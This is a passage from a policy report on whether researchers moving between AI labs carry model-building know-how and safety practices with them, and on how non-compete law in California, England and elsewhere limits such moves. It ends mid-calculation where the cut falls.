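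The survival figures probably overstate how much spinouts gain from their parent companies. Founders were mostly senior engineers and managers, who might have done well wherever they had worked before. Better companies may also hire better people, so their spinouts can do well even if the founders learned nothing there.

### How the AI spinouts and hiring drives have done

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, is the clearest success. It caught up with OpenAI in less than six years. The research group Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, beating the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later, Epoch put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Claude.

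Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, about 17 months after the company was founded. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) says the company trained the model from scratch and published the weights so that anyone can adapt it. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, or weights, and uses 41 billion of them at a time. Its initial training covered 45 trillion tokens, or small pieces of data. By a standard estimate, six times the active parameters times the tokens, this training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ computing operations. That is just above the level at which the Sanders bill starts to count a model, so a spinout can reach that level in well under two years.

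But Inkling isn't at the frontier. Thinking Machines admits the model is not the best and built it for firms to customize (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*).

Safe Superintelligence had not released a model by January 2026, according to Kahn and Goldman. Sutskever had said it might wait for a fundamental breakthrough in making powerful models safer and easier to control. The lack of a product therefore doesn't mean the research has failed, but outsiders have very little to judge it by.

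Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from several labs, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI has released the Grok series of models. In November 2026 Musk said the next model, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the International Business Times UK reported.

Meta's 2025 hiring drive was the most expensive attempt to buy a rival's knowledge directly. Wang and colleagues note that Meta cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division that October. In December 2026, the strongest public models still came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

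| Developer | Time since founding or hiring drive, at the end of 2026 | How the researchers arrived | Computing power | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Almost 6 years | As a group from OpenAI | Small at first, now very large | At the frontier |
| xAI | Over 3 years | From several labs | Very large | Behind Anthropic, by Musk's account |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2½ years | A few founders | Limited | No model by January 2026 |
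| Thinking Machines | Almost 2 years | Mostly from OpenAI, but several soon went back | Limited | One model, behind the frontier |
| Meta | 1½ years | Mostly one by one, from several labs | Very large | Behind the three leaders |

### Team, chips, time or luck?

Computing power may be necessary, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Meta and xAI had plenty of it. Kahn and Goldman point out that a new lab without customers can use nearly all its chips for research, whereas OpenAI also needs chips to run its products. But the big labs buy so many chips that Nvidia, the main supplier, serves them first, and a newcomer may not get enough.

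Anthropic's founders had worked together at OpenAI, like the analysts who took their teams along. Thinking Machines also began with a group from OpenAI but couldn't keep them. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and mentioned frustration over unclear product plans. New labs can rarely match the cash that Meta or OpenAI offers, and their shares are a riskier bet. When Anthropic started in 2021, rivals were not yet offering researchers hundreds of millions of dollars to leave.

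Comparing companies at the same age makes Thinking Machines look better. About 17 months after its founding, Anthropic had a working chatbot but had not released it, while Thinking Machines at that age had a large model that anyone could download. But the frontier was much further ahead by the time Thinking Machines reached that age, and it may keep advancing faster than a young company can.

Luck is harder to rule out. Character.ai and Inflection also started in 2021 or 2022 with very experienced founders from Google. Google later paid to get Character.ai's Shazeer back, and Microsoft hired Inflection's Suleyman and most of his staff in 2024. One success among three such companies is consistent with either a real advantage or luck.

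There will probably be more successes because so many people are now trying. Suppose each of the 40 or so new labs that Radical Ventures counts has a 5% chance of reaching the frontier, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A public owner whose researchers had founded several of these labs would have to worry about them as a group, even if each one looked likely to fail.

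### Why departing staff can't take all the credit

Most of the difference between the best models and the rest seems to come from computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, with its training compute, release date and developer. Computing power accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Lasting differences between companies explained only 14% to 18% across all the models.

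These estimates give a rough idea of what a valuable recruit could add. A tenfold increase in computing raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so a doubling would raise them by about 0.24. A researcher who brought a method that doubled the value of a lab's computing would raise a model's test score from 50% to about 56%. By comparison, the top model's training computing grew almost 5,000-fold over the period.

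Know-how mattered much more for small models. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing as small, little-known developers. This figure includes the benefits of good datasets and of using other models as teachers, so it doesn't measure what staff know. They also found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the better and worse models of the same companies, after allowing for release dates. With that much variation, a rival that hires the people behind a company's best model may partly be paying for luck.

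This analysis probably underestimates how much people contribute, because a developer's staff can affect how much computing power it can buy. Investors gave Thinking Machines $2 billion before it had a product, largely because of who its founders were, and it spent some of that on chips. Anthropic's founders had helped to show at OpenAI that larger models work better, which may be why they later raised so much money for computing. A regression attributes the resulting performance to the chips. The data also end before the most recent models, and a test of knowledge is a poor measure of skills such as hacking.

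Some of the knowledge that founders seem to bring from a rival is public. *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型* (箫雨, 2026) reports that Inkling's design draws on DeepSeek-V3, an openly published Chinese model. Thinking Machines also refined Inkling with data generated by Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model. Former OpenAI staff built Inkling, but anyone with enough money and skill could have used the same two sources. Kahn and Goldman note that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, have built competitive models without recruiting from the pool of researchers that the American labs fight over.

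Anthropic's later staff also deserve some of the credit. Its seven founders now make up fewer than one in 700 of its employees, and many of the others came from companies that no safety rule would have covered.

If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they would probably have used many of the same ideas there, with more computing power at first. So even if they deserved all the credit for Anthropic's models, those models would not measure how much the founders' departure added to the world's AI capabilities.

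## Do safety practices move with researchers too?

Since September 2023, a dozen AI developers have published safety policies, many modeled on Anthropic's. These policies seem to have spread through publication and government pressure, and researchers changing jobs played little visible part. Founders can bring safety practices to a new company more easily than employees can, but whether they do depends on what they believe.

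### The "Race to the Top"

Dario Amodei thinks competition for researchers can make the whole industry more careful. In November 2026 he described a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition pushes its rivals to follow. Rivals can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they have to match its practices if they want to hire the same people. When it also publishes detailed analyses of its risks, outsiders can oversee AI companies better.

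Recruits help spread responsible practices to other companies. When people choose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

In this account, a practice spreads to a rival because people decide not to work there. Nobody has to leave Anthropic for this to happen, so even if Amodei is right, we learn little from his account about what departing researchers take with them. The same pressure could also work against a safety rule. If a public owner halted a line of research and candidates began turning the lab down because of it, the lab's managers would have a good argument for asking the owner to relent.

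This argument flatters Amodei's own company, and he doesn't name a rival, a practice or a date that anyone could check. Another weakness, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may get a false impression of how much recruits care about them. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway. His larger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which makes its rivals hurry too. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but he accepts that its lead also speeds up the field.

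A recent example fits the theory fairly well without involving recruits. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and called on governments to require this of other frontier companies. By the end of November he could point to a White House accord that advocated similar steps across the industry, though he doesn't show that Anthropic's commitment caused it.

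### How written safety policies spread

Frontier safety policies, in which developers promise to add safeguards or hold back a dangerous model, are easier to trace. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, which is not an AI lab, METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first policy, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, followed that September.

The British government helped prompt OpenAI to adopt a policy like Anthropic's. Before its AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, it asked leading companies to set out their policies in nine areas, which it listed in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One was "responsible capability scaling", very close to the name of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In its reply, OpenAI promised a Preparedness Framework, which it published on 18 December. Anthropic's example may have shaped the contents,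 but the government's request, which had a public deadline, probably affected the timing.

Google DeepMind published its policy in May 2024, the month of a second summit, in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed there to publish such policies, and four more joined later. For the companies that already had one, the pledge changed little, and OpenAI described it as matching steps it had already taken. By December 2025, twelve of the 20 had published a policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not, including Mistral and Mustafa Suleyman's former company, Inflection. (IBM and Samsung had published documents of other kinds.)

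Then governments began to make such policies compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act contain similar requirements. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass the laws in California and New York, and another in Illinois. A company that lobbies for such a law can impose its own practice on rivals that would not have copied it voluntarily.

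The claim that rivals copied Anthropic has some independent support. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research group, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's policy. But anyone could download that policy, so rivals could copy it without hiring the people who wrote it. Conversations between former colleagues may have helped, since Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI less than three years before, but such conversations leave no public record.

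The best candidate for a safety practice that moved with a researcher is the case of Dylan Scandinaro, who left Anthropic for OpenAI's preparedness job, which already had a team and a published framework. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI first of nine companies for risk assessment, because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. Scandinaro can't have been responsible for much of that result, because OpenAI had been building up its testing since 2023 and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, only four months after his move.

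### Weaker rules spread too

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known part of its policy. It had said it would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, which implied that it would pause if they did not. Anthropic (2026) explained that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone, and that less careful developers could take the lead if it paused while others did not.

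Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. The reviewers don't say who copied whom. Anthropic's pledge had never been absolute, since a footnote to the second version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily have thought the company's commitment was more binding than it was.

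This counts against the "Race to the Top". A promise to stop when a model becomes too dangerous is surely among the practices that safety-minded recruits care about most. If competition for those recruits strongly influenced companies, it should have preserved that promise, especially at Anthropic, which built its reputation among them. Perhaps many of them agreed with the company that pausing alone would only help its rivals.

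The same four companies all once banned military uses of their models. Between 2024 and 2026, they gradually reversed those bans and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defense partners. Companies evidently watch one another when they loosen their rules as well as when they tighten them.

Anthropic's new policy formally commits the company to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective than its own and can match them at a similar cost.

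### Why a technique travels more easily than a rule

One part of Anthropic's old policy seems to have fared better than the pledge to pause. To meet its standard, the company developed classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material about chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reports that some other companies have adopted similar classifiers.

A researcher can bring a technique such as a classifier to a new job much more easily than a rule that stops a model's release. If she has built a classifier before, she can build another with a few colleagues and some computing time, and her new managers may welcome it because it lets them release a model with less risk of scandal.

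OpenAI's first framework shows how much such a rule needs. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the company would score each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the scores after safeguards were medium or lower, and it would stop developing a model whose risk it could not bring below critical. OpenAI (2023) set up a dedicated team and a Safety Advisory Group to apply these rules. The chief executive would make day-to-day decisions, and the board would be kept informed.

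Someone who left that team could easily describe the whole arrangement to a new employer. But she couldn't appoint an advisory group there, pay for months of tests or tell the chief executive to cancel a launch. Even the established labs haven't settled who can stop a launch. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of its executives.

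An unconstrained lab will probably adopt a new researcher's knowledge of how to make models more capable before it adopts their safety practices. A better training method saves money, so managers have good reason to try it, while a safety test uses computing power and may delay a product.

### What co-workers learn from each other

*Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2018) tests whether people change their conduct when they get new colleagues. It examines financial advisers in the United States whose firms merged. The advisers did not choose their new colleagues, which makes it easier to separate their colleagues' influence from the tendency of dishonest people to seek each other out.

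Suppose a buyer and the firm it acquires both have branches in Boston and Chicago, and the merger combines the branches in each city. The buyer's Boston advisers have a history of misconduct, and everyone else has a clean record. Of the acquired firm's advisers, only those in Boston now work alongside offenders. If they then commit more misconduct than the acquired firm's Chicago advisers, the firm's pay and policies can't explain the difference, because both groups share them. The 2015 version of the paper by Dimmock and colleagues makes this kind of comparison using 483 mergers from 1999 to 2011.

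Dimmock and Gerken (2018) report in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* that financial advisers were 37% more likely to commit misconduct if they met a new co-worker with a history of it. Each case led to another 0.59 cases on average through its effect on colleagues. Only about 1% of advisers at the merged firms committed fraud in a three-year period, so a typical adviser's risk would rise from roughly 1% to 1.4%.

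Good conduct seemed to spread less easily than misconduct. Dimmock and Gerken write that honest employees rarely get dishonest ones to change. The 2015 version also found that when two branches merged, advisers from the larger one influenced those from the smaller one more than the reverse. A few careful researchers who join a careless lab with thousands of employees would be like the advisers from the smaller branch.

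However, people at an AI lab have less reason to copy bad conduct, because a researcher who skips a safety test may only save some time, while an adviser who cheats clients makes money from it. Running a new test is also partly a skill, so colleagues might learn it more readily than honesty.

### Founders have the authority that employees lack

Researchers who start their own company don't have to persuade anyone. They can write a release rule on the first day, hire people to apply it, and refuse money from investors who object. Anthropic's founders did much of this, though they didn't publish their policy until 2023.

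Law firms provide evidence that founders carry over the habits of their old employers. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, traced 513 law firms in Silicon Valley over 50 years. Lawyers who had recently worked at another firm in the area founded 137 of them. New firms started by name partners, the most senior lawyers, resembled the parent firm more closely than the others did in the kinds of law they practiced and the number of junior lawyers per partner. If AI is similar, a chief scientist who leaves to found a lab will reproduce more of the old lab's organization than a junior researcher will.

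Founders also pass on bad habits. In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, Phillips (2005) found that founders were more likely to promote women in their own firms if they came from firms with a long history of women in leadership, and less likely to if they came from firms where women had mostly held junior positions. The effect was stronger among founders who had been lower-ranked employees, the reverse of the earlier result about structure. Junior people may copy their old employer's way of working because it is the only one they know, without asking how it affects women's careers.

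Founders in this study could pass on a practice without caring about it. A researcher who has tested every model for dangerous abilities before release may keep doing so at her own company simply because that is how she learned to release a model. But Phillips theorizes that a practice takes years to become this ingrained in a firm, and the labs' safety policies are new. No such policy existed when people left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2020, so they could not have taken one with them.

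### How the newest labs compare

The Future of Life Institute's index gives failing grades to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, the three labs it covers that were founded since 2023. None of the six older companies failed, though the best of them, Anthropic, got only a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Lab | Where its founders came from | Published safety policy | Grade in July 2026 |
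|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Several labs, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Yes, in 2025 | Failing |
| Mistral | Google DeepMind and Meta | None by June 2026 | Failing |
| DeepSeek | A Chinese hedge fund | None by June 2026 | Failing |
| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI and elsewhere | Not on METR's list of December 2025 | Not rated |
| Thinking Machines | Mainly OpenAI | Not on METR's list of December 2025 | Not rated |

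xAI shows how little a published policy can mean. Its framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, no tests of whether its models could automate AI research, and no procedure connecting a failed test to a decision about release. xAI's founding researchers came from labs that had, or soon would have, all of these things. In the institute's ranking the company fell from fourth place to seventh.

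Mistral promised to publish a policy when it signed the Seoul commitments, but more than two years later it was last in the ranking. The reviewers write that its leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them. Mistral's founders have as much authority as Anthropic's founders had, but they have used it differently.

Being a young company is a partial excuse. A company with 50 employees can't staff separate teams for biology, hacking and loss of control, though it can pay outside testers. But Anthropic published its policy about two and a half years after its founding, and Mistral and DeepSeek were each nearly three years old or older when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

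DeepSeek is a useful comparison because its founders, unlike those of xAI and Mistral, did not come from a frontier lab. If working at one reliably taught people caution, xAI and Mistral should have done clearly better on safety than DeepSeek. The differences were only slight. xAI had a safety policy, but Mistral ranked below both xAI and DeepSeek. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and DeepSeek's being subject to Chinese regulation complicates the comparison.

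Much less is known about the spinouts whose founders talk most about safety. Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines had released a model of its own when METR compiled its list, and Thinking Machines released Inkling after the institute had finished its research. Their absence from METR's list is therefore weak evidence about what they do now. Anyone can keep a copy of Inkling's weights, so Thinking Machines had to finish any safety checks before the release for them to make a difference.

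Such companies may not be legally required to have a safety policy for some time, because California's rule covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A spinout with many investors but few customers would fall below that threshold.

### What the old lab loses

Phillips also found that when a lawyer left to start a new firm, the old firm's failure rate rose to about four times what it would otherwise have been. He estimated that the rate was still about double after seven years and returned to normal after roughly 14. This was on top of the effect of ordinary departures at the same rank. The failure rate rose most, to around seven times the usual rate, when the new firm competed directly by working in more than half of the old firm's areas of law.

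A frontier lab would suffer much less than a law firm when researchers leave, because it keeps its chips and models, while a departing lawyer often takes clients along. But Phillips blames part of the damage on broken routines, and safety rules depend heavily on routines.

Written policies can outlast the people who cared about them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework outlasted Jan Leike's Superalignment team, and the company later published a second version. But applying a policy still takes judgment. Anthropic admits that it has often been unsure whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time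 such studies finished. When an experienced evaluator leaves, the developer loses much of its ability to make these decisions well.

Whether a safety researcher's move helps or hurts overall depends on how much power she has in each job. Suppose a rule removes 10 units of risk when a developer's safety team is fully staffed. Three members leave for a rival, and the rule then removes only 8. If the rival ignores most of their advice, they may remove 1 unit there, and the total reduction falls from 10 to 9. If the rival puts them in charge of releases and they remove 4, the total rises to 12.

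A lab with almost no safety staff can gain the most from its first few careful hires, since they can start with the obvious problems. But nobody at such a lab has to act on what those hires find. At xAI, as the reviewers describe it, a new evaluator could show that a model was dangerous and the company's own rules would not require it to change its plans.

A public owner would have another reason to worry about these departures. Its directors can't test models themselves, so they would normally rely on the lab's safety staff to tell them when a project has become dangerous. If those staff left, the owner might still have all its votes but not know when to use them.

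## Can non-compete clauses stop researchers from moving?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where courts don't enforce non-compete clauses against employees. A researcher there can resign and start at a rival within days. In London, a lab can keep a researcher away from rivals for up to about a year. Many technical secrets may lose most of their value in that time, but the researcher's judgment and contacts probably don't.

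A non-compete clause takes effect after a job ends, and in many countries the old employer pays nothing while it runs. Garden leave applies during the notice period, while the researcher is still on the payroll. A law that bans non-compete clauses may still allow garden leave.

### Why California labs can't use them

Section 16600 of the California Business and Professions Code (2024) voids any contract that restrains a person from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. Courts must read it broadly, in line with the state supreme court's 2008 decision in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*. The accounting firm had barred a tax manager from working for certain clients for 18 months after he left. It argued that such a narrow limit still left him free to practice his profession, but the court disagreed. Courts would probably also reject a clause that barred a departing researcher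 from only one line of research, such as models that improve their own training methods.

People do change labs in California very quickly, as Cat Wu and Lilian Weng did when they went to OpenAI.

Since 1 January 2024, section 16600.5 of the California Business and Professions Code has also made clauses that are void under California law unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed them, even if the whole job was outside the state. An employer that tries to enforce one commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue.

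Suppose a researcher in London has a 12-month non-compete clause, resigns, and takes a job in San Francisco. California law, as written, frees her from the clause immediately, but her old employer could go to an English court first, and the English and California courts might disagree. Redmond and Gressel (2024), in *Calif. Out-Of-State Noncompete Ban Faces Several Hurdles*, found that people who tried to use the new California law in its first months ran into serious procedural obstacles. A year after the law took effect, no California appeals court had ruled on how far it reaches, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law*.

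Courts in other states don't have to apply California law. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, moved to Los Angeles in 2024 to work for a competitor and argued that California law released him from a one-year non-compete clause. Federal courts in Massachusetts applied Massachusetts law instead and barred him from competing anywhere in the United States, including California. A researcher who joins a California lab from outside the state is therefore less protected from a non-compete than one who moves between two labs in San Francisco.

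### Other American states

The federal government tried to extend California's approach to the whole country. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a rule banning nearly all non-compete clauses. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, ruling that the commission had no power to issue it. The commission dropped its appeals in September 2025, so state law still determines whether a non-compete clause can be enforced.

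Washington State, home to Microsoft and Amazon, is moving toward California's position. On 23 March 2026 its governor signed a law that voids existing and future non-compete clauses from 30 June 2027, according to Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* (2026). The law also covers contract terms that take away pay or benefits from someone who joins a competitor. Until then, only employees earning less than $126,858.83 a year are protected, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Dramatically Shifts Its Restrictive Covenant Landscape* (2026), and few AI researchers earn that little.

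Faegre Drinker lists four other states with bans: California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma. WorldatWork adds Montana and Wyoming. The lists presumably differ because some bans have more exceptions than others.

Florida has gone the opposite way. Its CHOICE Act, in force since July 2025, lets employers use non-compete clauses of up to four years for people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county. It also allows up to four years of garden leave on base salary. Courts must normally order an employee who breaks such an agreement to stop. Four years is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the middle of 2026. However, none of the leading labs has its headquarters in Florida, and a researcher with other offers would have to be very well paid to sign.

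### English law and Google DeepMind's paid leave

In England a non-compete clause is enforceable only if the employer can show that it is reasonable. The employer needs a legitimate interest to protect, such as trade secrets, and the clause can't go further than that interest requires. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) notes that courts are likely to accept a clause lasting more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances.

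Even a clause that would fail in court can deter people from changing jobs. The loser of a case generally pays the winner's legal costs, so an employee who challenges her contract risks a large bill. In a YouGov survey cited by the department, about half of respondents thought their employer would be likely to enforce the clause. A researcher who could probably win might still prefer to wait six months rather than go to court.

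Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, uses these restrictions more visibly than any other lab. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company had put some of its British staff under six-month non-competes and some senior researchers under year-long ones, with pay. John Jumper's reported year of garden leave before he can start at Anthropic fits that pattern.

DeepMind's non-compete clauses haven't stopped people from leaving for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, though more might have left without them. Comparing how often its researchers in London and California leave for rivals would help show the clauses' effect, since the same company employs both groups but can enforce the clauses only in London. No such comparison seems to be public.

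Long waits may also put people off joining. Nolan reports that DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki Data counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Rivals were opening offices and growing quickly in those years, which could explain most of the fall. But a non-compete still gives a candidate a reason to choose an employer without one, especially if she expects to found a company one day.

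### Britain's plans to change the rules

In November 2025 the British government set out several ways to weaken non-compete clauses. It could limit how long they last, ban them altogether, ban them only below a certain salary, or combine a salary threshold with a time limit. An earlier government announced a three-month limit in May 2023 but never legislated for it.

The choice matters a great deal for AI researchers. A salary threshold would hardly affect them, since one suggested figure is £125,140 (Global Workplace Insider, *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses*, 2025) and many experienced researchers at a frontier lab earn more. A three-month limit would cut a 12-month clause by three-quarters, and a complete ban would remove it.

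Another version would set the limit by company size, for example three months for companies with more than 250 employees and six months for smaller ones. A researcher could then leave DeepMind for a small spinout after three months, but the spinout could make her wait six months before going back. If DeepMind were the constrained developer and the spinout were not, the law would delay researchers less when they left the safety rules behind than when they returned to them.

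In September 2026, 22 tech founders and executives signed an open letter asking ministers to ban long post-employment restrictions and curb long notice periods and garden leave. Koopman (2026), in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*, lists senior figures at Recursive Superintelligence, which is working on self-improving AI, among the signatories. They called labor mobility "a classic collective action problem", because no company wants to drop its restrictions while competitors keep theirs.

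On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-compete clauses. He wanted to stop them from being a "drag on innovation" but gave no details of how the law would work (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). The UK's competition regulator, the CMA, had already argued for reform in its response to the working paper. Employers still had little clarity after the autumn Budget, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

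Garden leave may matter more than non-compete clauses. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, argues that firms would use more of it if the clauses were banned, and that lawyers in London's financial district have alternatives ready. The working paper treated garden leave as a fairly benign substitute because employees are still paid. Ministers later seemed more wary of it. Lyon (2026), in *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses*, expected the crackdown to cover long notice periods, and Сизов (2026), in *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would look at such periods. If Britain bans non-compete clauses but keeps garden leave, DeepMind could rewrite its contracts and lose very little.

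### France, Germany and China

France and Germany enforce non-compete clauses but require employers to pay for them. In Germany, the former employer must pay at least half of the person's last earnings, and the clause can last at most two years. This is expensive for an ordinary company with many engineers, but it may be a small price for a frontier lab that wants to keep a researcher away from a rival.

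China also caps the clauses at two years and requires monthly compensation. Employers can use them only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who have to keep secrets, a group that would include most people who train large models. The table shows how the rules apply to a highly paid researcher in December 2026.

| Place | Developers based there | Can a lab use a non-compete clause? | Usual upper limit | Must the lab pay her while it runs? |
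|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | No | None | Does not apply |
| Washington State | Microsoft, Amazon | Yes, until 30 June 2027 | 18 months | Not if she resigns |
| Florida | None of the leading labs | Yes | 4 years | Only during garden leave |
| England | Google DeepMind | Yes, if reasonable | About 12 months | No, though DeepMind reportedly does |
| France | Mistral | Yes, if reasonable | Varies by industry | Yes |
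| Germany | None of the leading labs | Yes | 2 years | Yes, at least half her earnings |
| China | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI | Yes | 2 years | Yes |

### What happened when states changed their laws

The best evidence on whether non-compete clauses keep people from changing jobs comes from Michigan, which had banned them since 1905. In 1985 its legislature passed a new antitrust law that repealed the old statute, apparently without meaning to legalize the clauses. Employers could suddenly enforce them, and since nobody had lobbied for the change, it probably wasn't a response to something else happening in the state's job market.

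Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, used patents to follow inventors between employers. If an inventor's patent belonged to one company in 1983 and her next to another in 1987, she had probably changed jobs. They compared the change in Michigan after it began enforcing non-competes in 1985 with the change in states that still didn't enforce them, and accounted for the car industry's troubles. Job changes among Michigan's inventors fell by 8.1% relative to the other states, so about 92 of every 100 inventors who would have moved still did.

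The fall was steepest among inventors who specialized in a narrow field or whose skills were tied to one company. A narrow specialist has few possible employers outside her old company's competitors, so a clause that bars her from joining them leaves her little choice. The leader of a halted AI project is probably in that position, and the average for all inventors may understate how much a clause would affect her.

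The average also includes inventors who had never signed a clause. If half of Michigan's inventors had signed one, and the change in the law affected only them, their job changes would have fallen by about 16%. Patents record moves only for people who patent again, so an inventor who gave up research while waiting out a clause would look as if she had never moved.

In *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming used the same accident to show that inventors became more likely to leave Michigan for states that didn't enforce the clauses. The effect was stronger for inventors with more influential patents and more co-inventors. If researchers at British labs responded in the same way, long clauses in London would push the most valuable ones toward California, where a British public owner would have the least control.

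Hawaii made the opposite change in 2015, when it banned non-compete clauses for technology workers. In *Locked In?*, Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) found that the ban raised job mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. Hawaii's technology sector is small and has no frontier lab, but the effect is close in size to Michigan's.

A change of about a tenth, taken at face value, would do little for a safety rule. In this report's first example, a rule removed 10 units of risky work at a constrained lab and 3 units appeared elsewhere. If enforceable clauses stopped 8.1% of those 3 units, 2.76 would still appear and the leakage rate would fall from 0.3 to about 0.28.

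A non-compete clause may stop fewer moves in AI than it did in Michigan, because a rival that offers a researcher tens of millions of dollars can easily pay her to wait. But the patent studies measure only whether people moved, and in a field that changes as fast as AI, a year's delay may matter more than the moves a clause prevents.

### Fewer new companies

Non-compete clauses also seem to reduce the number of spinouts. Jessica Jeffers, in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024), used LinkedIn profiles to study what happened after American states made the clauses easier or harder to enforce. When enforcement became stricter, fewer employees left, and fewer new companies appeared in industries that depend on specialized knowledge. Existing companies in those industries invested more.

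According to the Department for Business and Trade, the FTC estimated that its national ban would have led to about 8,500 more new businesses a year, an increase of 2.7%, and 20% to 34% more patents. Spending on research and development might have stayed the same or fallen by up to 8.1%. These are projections from earlier studies, and the department notes that researchers still disagree about whether banning the clauses increases innovation.

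Most governments want more new companies and more shared knowledge, so they count these figures in favor of a ban on non-competes. A public owner that has halted dangerous research would count them against a ban, at least for that research. It can't easily keep that research from spreading while letting other knowledge spread, because the same clause that holds back the leader of the halted project would hold back a colleague who wants to use AI to design better batteries.

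A waiting period is also harder on a small company than on a large one. Anthropic can hold a job open for Jumper for a year, but a spinout with 18 months of funding can't wait a year for its chief scientist. Long non-competes may therefore steer people toward large rivals, where they could probably do more with what they know.

### How much is a year's delay worth?

Some of what a researcher knows goes out of date while she waits. There is no direct measure of how quickly AI secrets lose their value, but the falling cost of AI gives a very rough idea. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a secret loses value at the same speed, then:

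share of value left = 13^(−months of delay ÷ 12)

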